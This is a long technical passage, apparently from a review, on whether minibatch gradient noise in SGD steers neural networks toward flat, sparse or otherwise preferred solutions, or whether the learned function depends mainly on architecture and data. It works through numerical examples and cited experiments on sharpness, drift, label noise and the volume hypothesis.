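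The assumption about noise is also weak. For squared error, noise shrinks as the loss falls, as in the earlier examples of perfect fitting. Huang and Deng describe a calculation by Mori and colleagues in which the escape rate then depends on the logarithm of the loss barrier instead of its height. In one dimension, with noise variance proportional to aL, the escape time grows like a power of L_rim/L_floor, the ratio of the loss at the rim to the loss at the floor. The escape time therefore approaches infinity as the loss at the floor approaches zero. Barrier crossing could explain how SGD leaves an imperfect minimum, but not why it would end up at one perfect fit rather than another.

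### Minima that cannot hold SGD

A second argument does apply to perfect fits, and it doesn't assume barriers or continuous time. SGD stays at a perfect fit if it lands exactly on it, but if it is a tiny distance away, its steps may carry it further off.

Suppose that θ = 0 fits every example and that example i has loss hᵢθ²/2. Let a be the average of the curvatures hᵢ and s² their variance (s² no longer means the variance of the gradients). A minibatch with average curvature h multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. On average, one step therefore multiplies θ² by

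(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B,

and SGD stays close to the minimum, in this average sense, only if this is at most 1. Full-batch descent has no second term, so it requires only a ≤ 2/η. Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E used this kind of analysis in 2018 to show that a minimum must be both flat and uniform across examples to hold SGD.

Suppose one example in five has a curvature of 25 and the rest have a curvature of zero. The curvature then has mean a = 5 and standard deviation s = 10. With η = 0.1, full-batch descent halves θ at every step and converges. SGD with B = 1 multiplies θ by −1.5 one time in five and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average factor for θ² is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so SGD moves away from the minimum. With B = 8, the average factor is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so SGD converges.

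At B = 1, the continuous model instead predicts that the average of θ² grows at a rate of ηs²/B − 2a, which is 10 − 10 = 0, so the minimum appears to be exactly on the edge of stability. The results differ because the continuous model omits the overshoot of finite steps.

Wu and colleagues extended the argument to many parameters by using the structure of the noise. For squared error, the noise covariance is roughly 2L(θ)H near a perfect fit, so the noise is strong where the loss is high and concentrates in sharp directions. They need much less than this equation. They define an alignment factor

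μ = Tr(ΣH)/(2L‖H‖²),

where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures, and Tr is the trace. (Away from the minimum, a closely related matrix replaces H.) The noise alone contributes at least η²Tr(HΣ)/(2B) to the average loss after each step, which equals (η²μ‖H‖²/B)L. If μ is at least μ₀, the loss can stay bounded only when

‖H‖ ≤ √(B/μ₀)/η.

This limit on the Hessian's Frobenius norm does not depend on the number of parameters. The full-batch condition limits only the largest curvature, so the norm could reach 2,000/η in a network with a million parameters. The limit would also be much weaker if the noise were equally strong in every direction, because most of it would go into flat directions, where it barely affects the loss.

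In their most direct experiment, they ran full-batch gradient descent until it had nearly converged, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate, so any escape had to come from the noise. The small models they tested reached a region of high loss within ten steps. They then trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. The Frobenius norm stayed below the predicted limit and, for two of the networks, quite close to it.

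The experiment matters because the theorem concerns averages over runs, which can grow even when θ shrinks in almost every run, as in Ziyin and colleagues' examples. If half the training examples have a curvature of 9 and half have a curvature of 25, then with η = 0.1 and B = 1 the average of θ² grows by 13% per step, yet nearly every run returns to the minimum.

The stability argument also makes the early experiments harder to interpret. A larger learning rate lowers the full-batch sharpness limit, 2/η, so it excludes sharp minima even without noise. Huang and Deng report that full-batch descent tends to move into sharper regions until it reaches this limit, and that minibatch noise usually keeps sharpness lower. An experiment can therefore show that noise is responsible for flatness by comparing batch sizes, if training is long enough in both cases, but not by comparing learning rates.

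### Rare large jumps

All the calculations above assume the noise is Gaussian or use only its variance. In 2019, Umut Simsekli and colleagues argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are far more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Such noise would occasionally throw the parameters out of a valley. Escape would then depend mainly on the valley's width and hardly at all on its depth, which would favour wide minima more directly.

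Xie and colleagues reply that the evidence came from pooling the noise of all parameters into one histogram. If 99 parameters have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and one has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100, the pooled values look heavy-tailed even though each parameter's noise is Gaussian. When they compared noise across minibatches instead, the noise in a three-layer network looked close to Gaussian for batch sizes above 16. Huang and Deng describe the matter as unsettled and suggest that heavy tails could also come from noise whose size depends on the parameters or, in language models, from the very unequal frequencies of words.

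Even if the gradient noise has heavy tails, they may not explain much in a large network. Wu and colleagues point out that a valley's volume changes exponentially with the number of parameters, so escape times that depend on volume do not account for the fast escapes they saw.

### Sharpness without a change of function

Apart from whether noise leads to flat minima, researchers dispute whether flatness indicates anything about the trained network. For example, a model might output θ₁θ₂x, where x is 1 or −1 and the correct output is x. Every setting with θ₁θ₂ = 1 fits perfectly and computes the same function. With half the squared error as the loss, the sharpness at such a setting is θ₁² + θ₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼).

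Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this objection in 2017 for networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 leaves the output unchanged. Such rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction, so sharpness in this sense cannot by itself determine how well a network does on new data.

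The objection is weaker against networks that SGD produces. Nobody rescales those weights after training, and if noise keeps the layers balanced, comparing the sharpness of two such networks might still be fair. There is also a formal argument for flatness. According to Huang and Deng, a guarantee called a PAC-Bayes bound becomes tighter when a network can tolerate large random changes to its weights. But such a bound only limits how badly a flat minimum can generalise, and does not imply that sharp minima generalise badly.

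Rescaling also undermines a common way of displaying the evidence. Keskar and colleagues and Jastrzębski and colleagues plotted the loss along the straight line between two trained networks to see which was sharper. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that such plots can mislead. Between the minima (1, 1) and (4, ¼), the loss is proportional to t²(1 − t)², where t runs from 0 to 1 along the line. This curve is symmetric, so the two minima look equally sharp, although one is eight times as sharp as the other.

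A more recent objection goes back to what SGD prefers. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, start from earlier results that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the minibatch gradient. Among equally good minima, it then favours the one with the smallest gradient fluctuations. For squared error, each output of the network contributes its squared gradient to the sharpness, but it contributes that gradient multiplied by the variance of its label noise to the fluctuations. (Label noise here includes fixed errors that the network cannot fit.)

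Suppose a network has two outputs whose label noise has variances of 100 and 1. At one minimum the squared gradients of both outputs are 4, and at another they are 3 and 10. The second minimum is sharper (13 against 8) but has smaller fluctuations (310 against 404), so SGD would favour it. If the variances were equal, the two measures would rank the minima the same way.

Xu and colleagues solved deep linear networks exactly and found that SGD selects the flattest minimum only when label noise is equally strong in every output direction. In one two-layer example, the solution is about 2.3 times as sharp as the flattest minimum when label noise is ten times as large on one output as on the other, and 18 times as sharp when it is a hundred times as large. They also trained nonlinear networks, including a transformer (the architecture of current language models), and sharpness again rose as the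 label noise became more uneven. In a linear network, switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the rise, which is good evidence that minibatch noise caused it.

Their solution assumes a small learning rate and enough training time to reach the favoured minimum. At large learning rates the stability limit still applies, and they acknowledge that it might suppress the move towards sharpness. The two results are compatible because stability limits sharpness, while the pattern of the noise influences where below that limit training ends. Only the stability limit is a general reason to expect flat minima.

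### What a preference for flatness would predict

The learning rate and batch size can be used to predict, before training, roughly how sharp a trained network can be. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this works reasonably well for image classifiers trained with squared error, once the alignment factor is known. Repeated runs of the same training recipe would then have similar sharpness, but they could still disagree on individual predictions because many minima can lie below the same sharpness limit.

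The cow-and-grass model is an extreme case because its loss has the same curvature at every point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. A preference for flat minima therefore cannot favour a network that relies on the cow over one that relies on the grass. Mulayoff and Michaeli argue more generally that when the training inputs to a linear network do not cover every direction, different functions can have identical loss landscapes around them.

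Adding a layer makes flatness slightly more informative. If each θ is replaced with a product of two weights and half the photographs contain cows, the flattest way to implement a given pair (θ₁, θ₂) has a sharpness of |θ₁| + |θ₂|. This is 4 for (3, −1), where θ₁ and θ₂ partly cancel, and 2 for (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). A strong preference for flatness would exclude (3, −1) but leave the other three tied, though each gives a different output for a cow on a beach.

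## The view that noise moves training along a set of equally good solutions

Theories of escape and stability concern minima that SGD leaves or cannot stay in. When equally good solutions form a connected set, SGD can move along the set without crossing a barrier or changing the loss. Full-batch gradient descent stops where it first reaches such a set, because the gradient there is zero. In many models, gradient noise makes the parameters drift slowly and steadily along the set, even though the noise averages to zero.

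### How zero-mean noise produces a drift

Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the average loss is lowest when w₁w₂ = 1. Even when the product is 1, errors in individual labels push it up or down. If g is the slope of a minibatch's loss with respect to the product, the gradient is gw₂ for w₁ and gw₁ for w₂, so the smaller weight has the larger gradient.

From (w₁, w₂) = (2, ½), with η = 0.1 and g equally likely to be 1 or −1, one step of SGD leads to (1.95, 0.3) or (2.05, 0.7). The average of these two points is still (2, ½), but the difference w₁² − w₂² falls from 3.75 to 3.7125 in both cases. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a step always multiplies this difference by 1 − η²g². Because g is squared, steps with opposite signs of g reduce the difference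 equally instead of cancelling.

The step also moves the weights off the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the slope of the average loss then brings them back. Small steps back hardly change w₁² − w₂², so the weights return to about (1.991, 0.502), slightly nearer to (1, 1) than before. If each weight instead received independent noise of equal strength, the average of w₁² − w₂² would stay at 3.75. The drift therefore requires noise that is stronger in one weight than the other.

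### The modified objective

A more general method is to look for a slightly different loss on which smooth descent would imitate SGD. Gradient flow is the idealised path that follows the slope of the loss continuously. Over a time η it moves the parameters by

−η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L,

up to smaller terms, where H is the Hessian. The second term appears because the slope changes along the way. One step of gradient descent moves by −η∇L only. Adding ηR to the loss changes the flow's movement by −η²∇R, which cancels the extra term if ∇R = ½H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so R = ¼‖∇L‖² has the required property.

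For SGD, the same correction applies to the loss ℓ_B of each minibatch. Averaging over minibatches gives

F = L + (η/4) E‖∇ℓ_B‖².

Researchers call F the entropic loss. Xu and colleagues used the same objective to argue that SGD can move towards sharper minima. If the examples in a minibatch are independent, the second term splits into two parts:

(η/4) E‖∇ℓ_B‖² = (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) Tr Σ,

where Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. In the earlier four-example model at θ = 5, the average squared gradient is 14, which is the square of the mean (4) plus the variance (10).

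The first part comes from taking finite steps and is also present in full-batch descent. It is zero wherever the full gradient is zero, so it is zero at every point on a manifold of minima. The second part comes from noise and shrinks as the batch grows. It is the only part of F that can vary on the manifold, so F implies a drift towards the points with the least gradient noise.

SGD applies different minibatches one after another, and their combined effect need not equal the average of their separate corrections. The step from single minibatches to their average is therefore not a proof, and experiments are needed to find where the prediction holds.

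### Learning the identity function

*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this view on a network that has to return its own input. Each layer is residual, so it multiplies its input by a trainable matrix R and adds the result to the input. This is the same as multiplying the input by W = I + R, where I is the identity matrix. Two layers return every input unchanged if W₂W₁ = I. This holds when both trainable matrices are zero, and also when W₁ is any invertible matrix and W₂ is its inverse. The training labels are the inputs plus fresh random errors, so the gradients stay noisy at every solution.

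With a single input and output, the solutions form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. If the loss is the squared error and both the input and the label error have a variance of 1, the average squared gradient on the curve is

4(w₁² + w₂²) = 4(w₁² + w₁⁻²).

The noise part of F is therefore (η/B)(w₁² + w₁⁻²). The sum w₁² + w₁⁻² is 4.25 at w₁ = 2 and reaches its minimum of 2 at w₁ = 1 and w₁ = −1. In Arditi and colleagues' runs, SGD quickly reached the curve, then drifted along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The initial weights determined which, because the curve has two separate branches and small steps along one never lead to the other.

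With several inputs and outputs, the label noise may be stronger in some directions than in others. Let λ be its variance in one direction, and a the factor by which W₁ stretches that direction, so that W₂ multiplies it by 1/a. The noise part of F is then proportional to the sum over directions of

a² + λ/a².

Setting the derivative to zero gives a⁴ = λ. The stretching factors of a matrix are its singular values, so the singular values of the first layer should be the fourth roots of the label noise variances. If the variances in two directions are 1.9 and 0.1, the singular values should be about 1.17 and 0.56 in the first layer, and about 0.85 and 1.78 in the second. The product of the two layers is the identity, but neither layer is close to the identity on its own.

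Weight decay favours R = 0, where every singular value is 1. If its coefficient equals that of the noise term, the predicted singular values for the first layer are 1.12 and 0.80. No finite weight decay brings them exactly to 1.

Arditi and colleagues trained networks with 16 inputs and outputs. When the label noise was equally strong in every direction, all 16 seeds produced layers close to rotations or reflections, as λ = 1 requires. The rotations differed between seeds. The theory does not determine which rotation results, because any rotation in the first layer followed by its reverse in the second has the same gradient noise. Adding weight decay brought the layers close to the identity.

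For uneven noise, the fourth-root rule closely matched the average singular values of five runs, and the values varied very little between runs. In six runs at each depth from three to five layers, the uneven noise affected only the first and last layers, as predicted.

The outcome changes if each trainable matrix R is itself a product PQ. The network can compute the same functions as before, but the gradient for each factor is now multiplied by the other factor. The noise disappears only at the solution where every P and Q is zero, because every example's gradient is zero there. SGD should therefore move to R = 0 even without weight decay, and it did in six runs for each kind of noise. The contribution of the trainable matrices, relative to the input, fell to about 0.002, compared with about 0.9 when R was trained directly with equal noise. Networks with ReLU units behaved similarly.

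Predicting which solution the noise favours therefore requires knowing how the network is parameterised as well as which functions it can compute. The method has also failed in one simple case, where Arditi and colleagues made the inputs uneven as well as the label noise, with the main directions of the two at 45° to each other. The trained layers differed noticeably from the prediction, and smaller learning rates did not remove the difference. Arditi and colleagues do not know in general when minimising F gives the right answer.

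### Label noise and flat solutions

Mathematicians have proved more about networks that fit their training set perfectly while SGD perturbs the labels afresh at every step. Suppose that z is the position along the floor of a valley and y is the distance from it, with a loss of a(z)y²/2. For squared error, label noise of variance σ² causes gradient noise of variance a(z)σ²/B across the valley. By the formula for a one-dimensional bowl, y then has a variance of about ησ²/(2B), whatever the curvature a(z). The slope of the loss along the floor is a′(z)y²/2, which averages to

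a′(z) · ησ²/(4B).

An additional loss of ησ²a(z)/(4B) would produce this slope. SGD therefore drifts towards the widest part of the valley. With many parameters, the trace of the Hessian replaces a(z), and the noise part of F gives the same expression.

Guy Blanc and colleagues proved a local version of this result in 2020. They showed that SGD with label noise moves away from a perfect fit if a small change along the set of perfect fits would reduce the trace to first order. Damian and colleagues point out that the movement covered by that proof is too small to affect a network's predictions. By combining a series of these movements, they proved that SGD comes close to a stationary point of the loss plus a sharpness penalty, in a number of steps polynomial in the required accuracy. A stationary point need not be the flattest solution available. Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora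 developed a general mathematical framework for this kind of motion after the loss reaches zero.

Damian and colleagues also calculated the penalty for larger learning rates. A direction with curvature a contributes

−(1/2η) ln(1 − ηa/2),

which is close to a/4 when ηa is small. It is about 39% higher than a/4 at ηa = 1 and more than 2.5 times as high at ηa = 1.8. Large steps therefore penalise the sharpest directions more heavily than the small-step theory suggests.

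They tested the effect on an 18-layer image classifier, using two starting points that fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set but did badly on new images. One came from full-batch training, with a test accuracy of 76%. The other came from first memorising random labels, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, with a test accuracy of 48%. SGD that randomly changed labels with a probability of 0.2 escaped from both. It reached the same test accuracy as ordinary SGD started at random weights when it began from the first point, and came within 1% of it when it began from the second. Sharpness fell as test accuracy rose.

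The second result contrasts with Liu and colleagues' finding that plain SGD remained near such a starting point. This second result is good evidence that persistent noise can move a real network a long way through nearly perfect fits. The evidence that flatness caused the better accuracy is weaker, because the noise may also have changed other properties of the network. Damian and colleagues report only three seeds for each setting.

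### Noise that varies with position

The drift can also favour solutions that use few features. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied a model with output v₁²x₁ + v₂²x₂ + …, in which only a few of the weights should be nonzero. With learning rate η, a label error s changes each weight from vⱼ to vⱼ(1 + ηsxⱼ). If this factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average weight does not change, but one step of each multiplies the weight by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A weight that does not help the fit therefore shrinks in nearly every run, while the slope of the loss restores the useful ones. Noise that added 0.1 or −0.1 to the weight, whatever its size, would not shrink it in this way.

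HaoChen and colleagues proved that SGD with label noise recovers the few correct weights with probability at least 0.9, even when the initial weights are very large and there are far fewer examples than parameters. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction fails in the same model, because there are so many solutions with large weights that the parameters never settle into a stable distribution. The proof requires label errors that grow at least as fast as the square of the number of parameters, and a learning rate that falls in three stages.

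Their experiment on a standard image classifier suggests that the pattern of the noise matters in practice too. Large minibatches did worse than small ones. Adding Gaussian noise, even at the best strength they could find, improved the large-batch result by only about 2%. Label noise improved it by about 15%, enough to match the small-batch result.

One informal reason to expect SGD to drift towards low noise is an analogy with a grain of pollen in unevenly heated water. Water molecules strike the grain harder where the water is hot, so it soon leaves hot regions and lingers in cold ones. SGD might likewise linger where gradient noise is weak. One objection is that slow movement alone does not make particles accumulate. For example, air moves slowly through the gaps in a pile of rocks, but at a uniform temperature it is no denser there than in the rest of the room.

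Whether random motion favours quiet regions depends on what determines the size of each step. A particle hopping between a noisy place and a quiet one illustrates this. If its hopping rate depends on the place it is leaving, and it leaves the noisy place at twice the rate, it spends twice as long in the quiet place. If the rate depends on the passage between them, it is the same in both directions, and the particle spends equal time in each. SGD resembles the first case because it computes its gradient at the current parameters before it moves. The objection therefore does not refute the argument for SGD, but it does show that uneven random motion does not always favour quiet regions.

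With many parameters, however, there may be no single measure of noise strength that keeps falling during training. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD circles forever. In such a case, even if we knew the noise at every point, we could not derive from it a quantity that training minimises.

### Sparse networks and collapsed units

HaoChen and colleagues' model is closely related to diagonal linear networks, which replace each weight of a linear model with a product uᵢvᵢ. Pesme and colleagues argued in 2021 that gradient noise in these networks promotes sparse solutions, which have few nonzero weights. Aladrah and colleagues designed a formula for each weight so that noise would push it towards −1 or +1. Their model recovered two-valued weights about as well as a model with a tuned penalty for other values.

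A related effect can remove whole units. If a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, it receives no gradient, so SGD leaves them at zero. Suppose both weights have the same small value, and the slope of the loss with respect to their product is 2.8 or −3.2 with equal probability. The average slope is −0.2, so full-batch gradient descent makes the weights grow. SGD with η = 0.1 multiplies both weights by 0.72 or 1.32 at each step. One step of each kind multiplies them by about 0.95, so they shrink towards zero even though the unit would reduce the loss, as in Ziyin and colleagues' examples. With η = 0.01, the combined factor is 1.003, so the weights grow.

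In 2023, Feng Chen and colleagues studied this attraction to simpler subnetworks, which they called stochastic collapse. Arditi and colleagues' factored network is another instance, since it tends toward a solution where all the gradients vanish. Collapse makes the final network simpler and so easier to describe in advance, but it is not always desirable, as with the useful unit in the example.

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, proved a different kind of collapse. In an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, the incoming weights and biases of all the units end up along a finite number of directions. There are at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. For ten inputs in general position on a plane, P is 46, so 91 units would be enough.

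The theorem's bound is 999,001 directions for a thousand such inputs on a plane and vastly larger for inputs with hundreds of features, so it places no practical limit on the width of a typical image classifier. Liang and colleagues also add Gaussian noise and weight decay, then let the added noise fade to zero. They leave open whether the trained network approaches a single limit as the noise fades. The result is therefore weak evidence about minibatch noise, which may not cause the collapse.

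### Which properties the drift makes predictable

Drift reduces run-to-run spread when the noise pushes training towards a particular solution that all the runs can reach. In the identity task, the starting weights would determine the balance between layers if there were no noise. Noise makes the singular values a function of the label noise, so someone who knows the label noise can calculate them before training. Sparsity in HaoChen and colleagues' model is predictable in the same way, and in that model the few remaining weights also determine behaviour on new inputs.

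Large models can also have predictable averages without any preferred final point. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) showed that when these networks are trained on fresh Gaussian data, the loss and the average curvature follow curves predicted by an equation as the number of inputs d grows, even with large steps. The error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d, so a network with 100 times as many inputs would stay roughly ten times closer to the predicted curve. Individual weights can still differ from run to run, but their separate fluctuations cancel in the averages.

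Such predictions can miss how a model weights two features relative to each other, as in the cow-and-grass model. Let θ₁ = u₁v₁ and θ₂ = u₂v₂, and suppose that the labels are noisy. The slope g is the same for both features because they always appear together. Label noise makes each u equal to its v in size, just as it balances w₁ and w₂. Once u₁ = v₁ and u₂ = v₂, every step multiplies all four weights by 1 − ηg, so the ratio of θ₁ to θ₂ no longer changes.

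If training starts with u₁ = v₁ = 0.3 and u₂ = v₂ = 0.1, θ₁ is nine times θ₂ throughout. SGD then ends near (1.8, 0.2) whatever the order of the minibatches, and the network relies mainly on the cow. Exchanging the starting values makes it rely mainly on the grass. The noise never changes the ratio, so SGD does not drift towards (2, 0) or (0, 2). Aladrah and colleagues calculate that balanced weights occupy more volume near θ = 0, which would otherwise favour those two solutions.

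### Time, step size and lasting noise

Drift is much slower than learning. In the one-dimensional identity task with η = 0.01, an error in the product w₁w₂ near (1, 1) halves about every 17 steps. The imbalance w₁² − w₂² takes about 1,700 steps to halve with B = 1, and about 110,000 with B = 64. Halving the learning rate doubles the time the error takes to halve, but quadruples the time the imbalance takes at either value of B. Arditi and colleagues trained their small networks for up to two million steps in the main tests.

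A falling learning rate can stop the drift before the weights reach the preferred solution. The total drift depends on the sum of the squared learning rates, which the classical Robbins–Monro conditions require to be finite. If g is always 1 or −1 and the learning rate at step n is 0.1/n, SGD removes less than 2% of the imbalance, however long it runs. The final weights then depend mostly on where training first reached the set of solutions.

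The drift also requires continuing noise, so it stops once a network fits every example perfectly, unless the user keeps perturbing the labels or adds some other randomness. When language models train on fresh text, the gradients remain noisy even for the best predictions, because several next words are often possible. But the theorems do not cover such models. They mostly concern linear or one-hidden-layer networks trained with small steps and plain SGD, whereas developers usually train large language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter and has a different bias.

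## The view that noise matters little to which function is learned

Gradient noise can affect which of two functions a network learns only if training could plausibly end at either. According to a rival view, training usually could not, because almost all the parameter settings that fit the training data compute nearly the same function. The learned function would then depend mainly on the network's architecture and data, and minibatches would only reduce the computation needed to find it.

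### Counting parameter settings

Suppose a model outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. Each input is 0 or 1, and each of the three parameters is −1, 0 or 1. The 27 possible settings of the parameters compute 13 different functions, and some functions come from many more settings than others.

| Function | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Each of 11 others, such as "x₁ and x₂" | 1 |

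If the training examples are the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), both with the correct output 0, then 15 settings fit them. Twelve of these always output 0, and the other three each compute a different function. Picking a fitting setting at random therefore gives the "always 0" function 80% of the time. A training algorithm would have to be strongly biased toward one of the other three settings to learn a different function often.

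The imbalance can be far greater in a large network, because a simple function leaves many weights free. If a network has 20 weights that can each take two values, 32,768 settings of the weights produce a function that needs particular values for only five of them, while just one setting produces a function that needs particular values for all 20.

When weights are continuous, researchers can compare sets of them by volume instead of by counting. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, define the volume of a set of weights as the probability that weights drawn at random from a fixed distribution fall in that set, given that they fit the training data. The volume hypothesis is that weights that do well on new data have much more volume than weights that do badly. In Bayesian terms, the fixed distribution is the prior, and the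 distribution of the draws that fit is the posterior.

### Comparing SGD with random sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested whether SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling would. They trained binary classifiers and defined a function as the list of labels a network gives to a small test set, usually of 100 items. For 100 items, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible lists.

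To estimate the SGD probability of each function, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random initial weights and counted how often each list of labels appeared. They usually stopped a run as soon as the network made no training errors. The Bayesian probability is the chance that random weights produce the same list, given that they fit the training set. Sampling random weights until some labelled 10,000 training images correctly would be infeasible, so they used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that exactly matches a randomly initialised network with infinitely wide layers. For squared-error loss they could sample from this distribution directly. For cross-entropy loss they needed a further, less accurate approximation.

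Their main test used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each probability. For these common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was also close, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found strong correlations in other cases, including convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and several variants of SGD such as Adam.

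They explain the agreement by comparing a function's volume with its basin of attraction, the set of initial weights from which training reaches it. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, a function with a huge volume will probably also have a large basin. The agreement therefore does not require SGD to sample the whole landscape, because SGD is likely to reach a high-volume function first.

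This explanation implies that the match should weaken when volumes are more even, and it did. When the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels, the Bayesian calculation predicted poorly which functions training would find. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. Average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

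Batch size also affected the error. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, which is fair when compared with volumes that differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, but an error rate that more than doubles is a large effect for anyone who uses the network. They separate the question of why overparameterised networks do well on new data at all from how tuning improves them, and regard most of the evidence on batch size and flatness as relevant to tuning.

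The agreement may also be less surprising than the number 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole list of labels is close to the product of the probabilities of its individual labels. If the same few images are ambiguous for both SGD and the Gaussian process, the two methods will agree on the common lists. Most runs stopped at the first perfect fit, so slow drift along a manifold of minima had little time to affect the result. One test with another optimiser, Adagrad, continued for 64 more passes and gave a similar correlation, but that is about 20,000 steps at a batch size of 32, far fewer than the two million over which Arditi and colleagues observed drift.

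### Training by guessing

A more direct test dispenses with gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew every weight of a small image classifier uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until a draw labeled all the training images correctly. They call this method guess and check. The network had over 10,000 parameters, and the training sets contained between 2 and 32 images from two classes. A random guess would match 32 random labels about once in four billion tries, so the training sets had to be small.

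The guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD, but Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, measured after normalising the weights. They acknowledge that without this grouping SGD would do much better, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. They also showed that the same architecture can fit every training image and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. On larger training sets, they replaced guessing with search methods that use no gradients and again found similar accuracy, but they don't count this as direct support for the volume hypothesis.

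Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the similarity to the initial weights. Drawing weights between −1 and 1 gives a network very large outputs, so its loss and gradients are tiny as soon as it classifies the training images correctly, and SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With the smaller initial weights that are standard in practice, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because rescaling a layer does not change which class these networks choose.

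They also ran SGD starting from guessed networks that already fit every training image, and this improved test accuracy in almost all cases. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guessing, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Making them deeper hurt guessing and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, at least for small training sets.

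Peleg and Hein's results are good evidence against the claim that all methods of fitting the data do equally well, but much weaker evidence that gradient noise explains the difference. SGD differs from guessing weights because it follows the gradient from small initial weights, and full-batch gradient descent also does this, without minibatch noise.

Alexander and colleagues prove that this difference can matter without any noise. In their problem, a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The true table has low rank, meaning that a few row and column patterns generate all of it. When the weight matrices are very wide, the entries of a random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Fitting the measurements then gives no information about the unmeasured part of the table, so on that part guess and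 check does no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. Full-batch gradient descent from small initial weights provably recovers the table in a two-layer version of the problem.

Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so if the true table also has rank one, a guess that fits the measurements is probably right everywhere. In experiments on 5 × 5 tables with 15 measurements, guessing got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent with linear units did well at every width and depth tested. The theorems cover only certain activation functions, and the one about depth also requires linear units and a rescaling of the weights. They therefore don't show what happens in an image classifier, where Peleg and Hein found that depth made guessing worse.

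Differences in training set size may explain some of the conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that the experiments for and against the hypothesis used training sets of different sizes. They studied intermediate sizes in binary networks, using a sampling method that estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. This method avoids having to draw random weights until some happen to fit the training data. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. If that continues at realistic sizes, the large gap that Peleg and Hein found with 16 images may overstate the optimiser's role.

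There is now also a proof for deep networks with continuous weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all bounded settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can already represent the true function closely, the large network contains an enormous volume of settings that compute nearly the same function. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network is noticeably wrong is then at most about

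wdWD/n,

ignoring logarithms and a constant. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights.

Madhow and Wang's bound grows with the width W, so it does not contradict Alexander and colleagues' result that guessing fails in very wide models with a fixed amount of data. Madhow and Wang also allow a small fraction ε of the labels to be wrong, though the network must still fit them. The error bound is then roughly Wε in their main case. At a width of 1,000, this is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, so it does not explain why much noisier datasets still produce useful networks.

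### Matching SGD with the full dataset

Comparing SGD with guessing tests the gradient and its noise together. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed only the minibatches. They trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch and reached 95.68% accuracy, comparable to a well-tuned SGD baseline. Both runs used random data augmentation. When they also removed the random augmentation, so that training followed the exact gradient of a fixed loss, they still reached over 95%.

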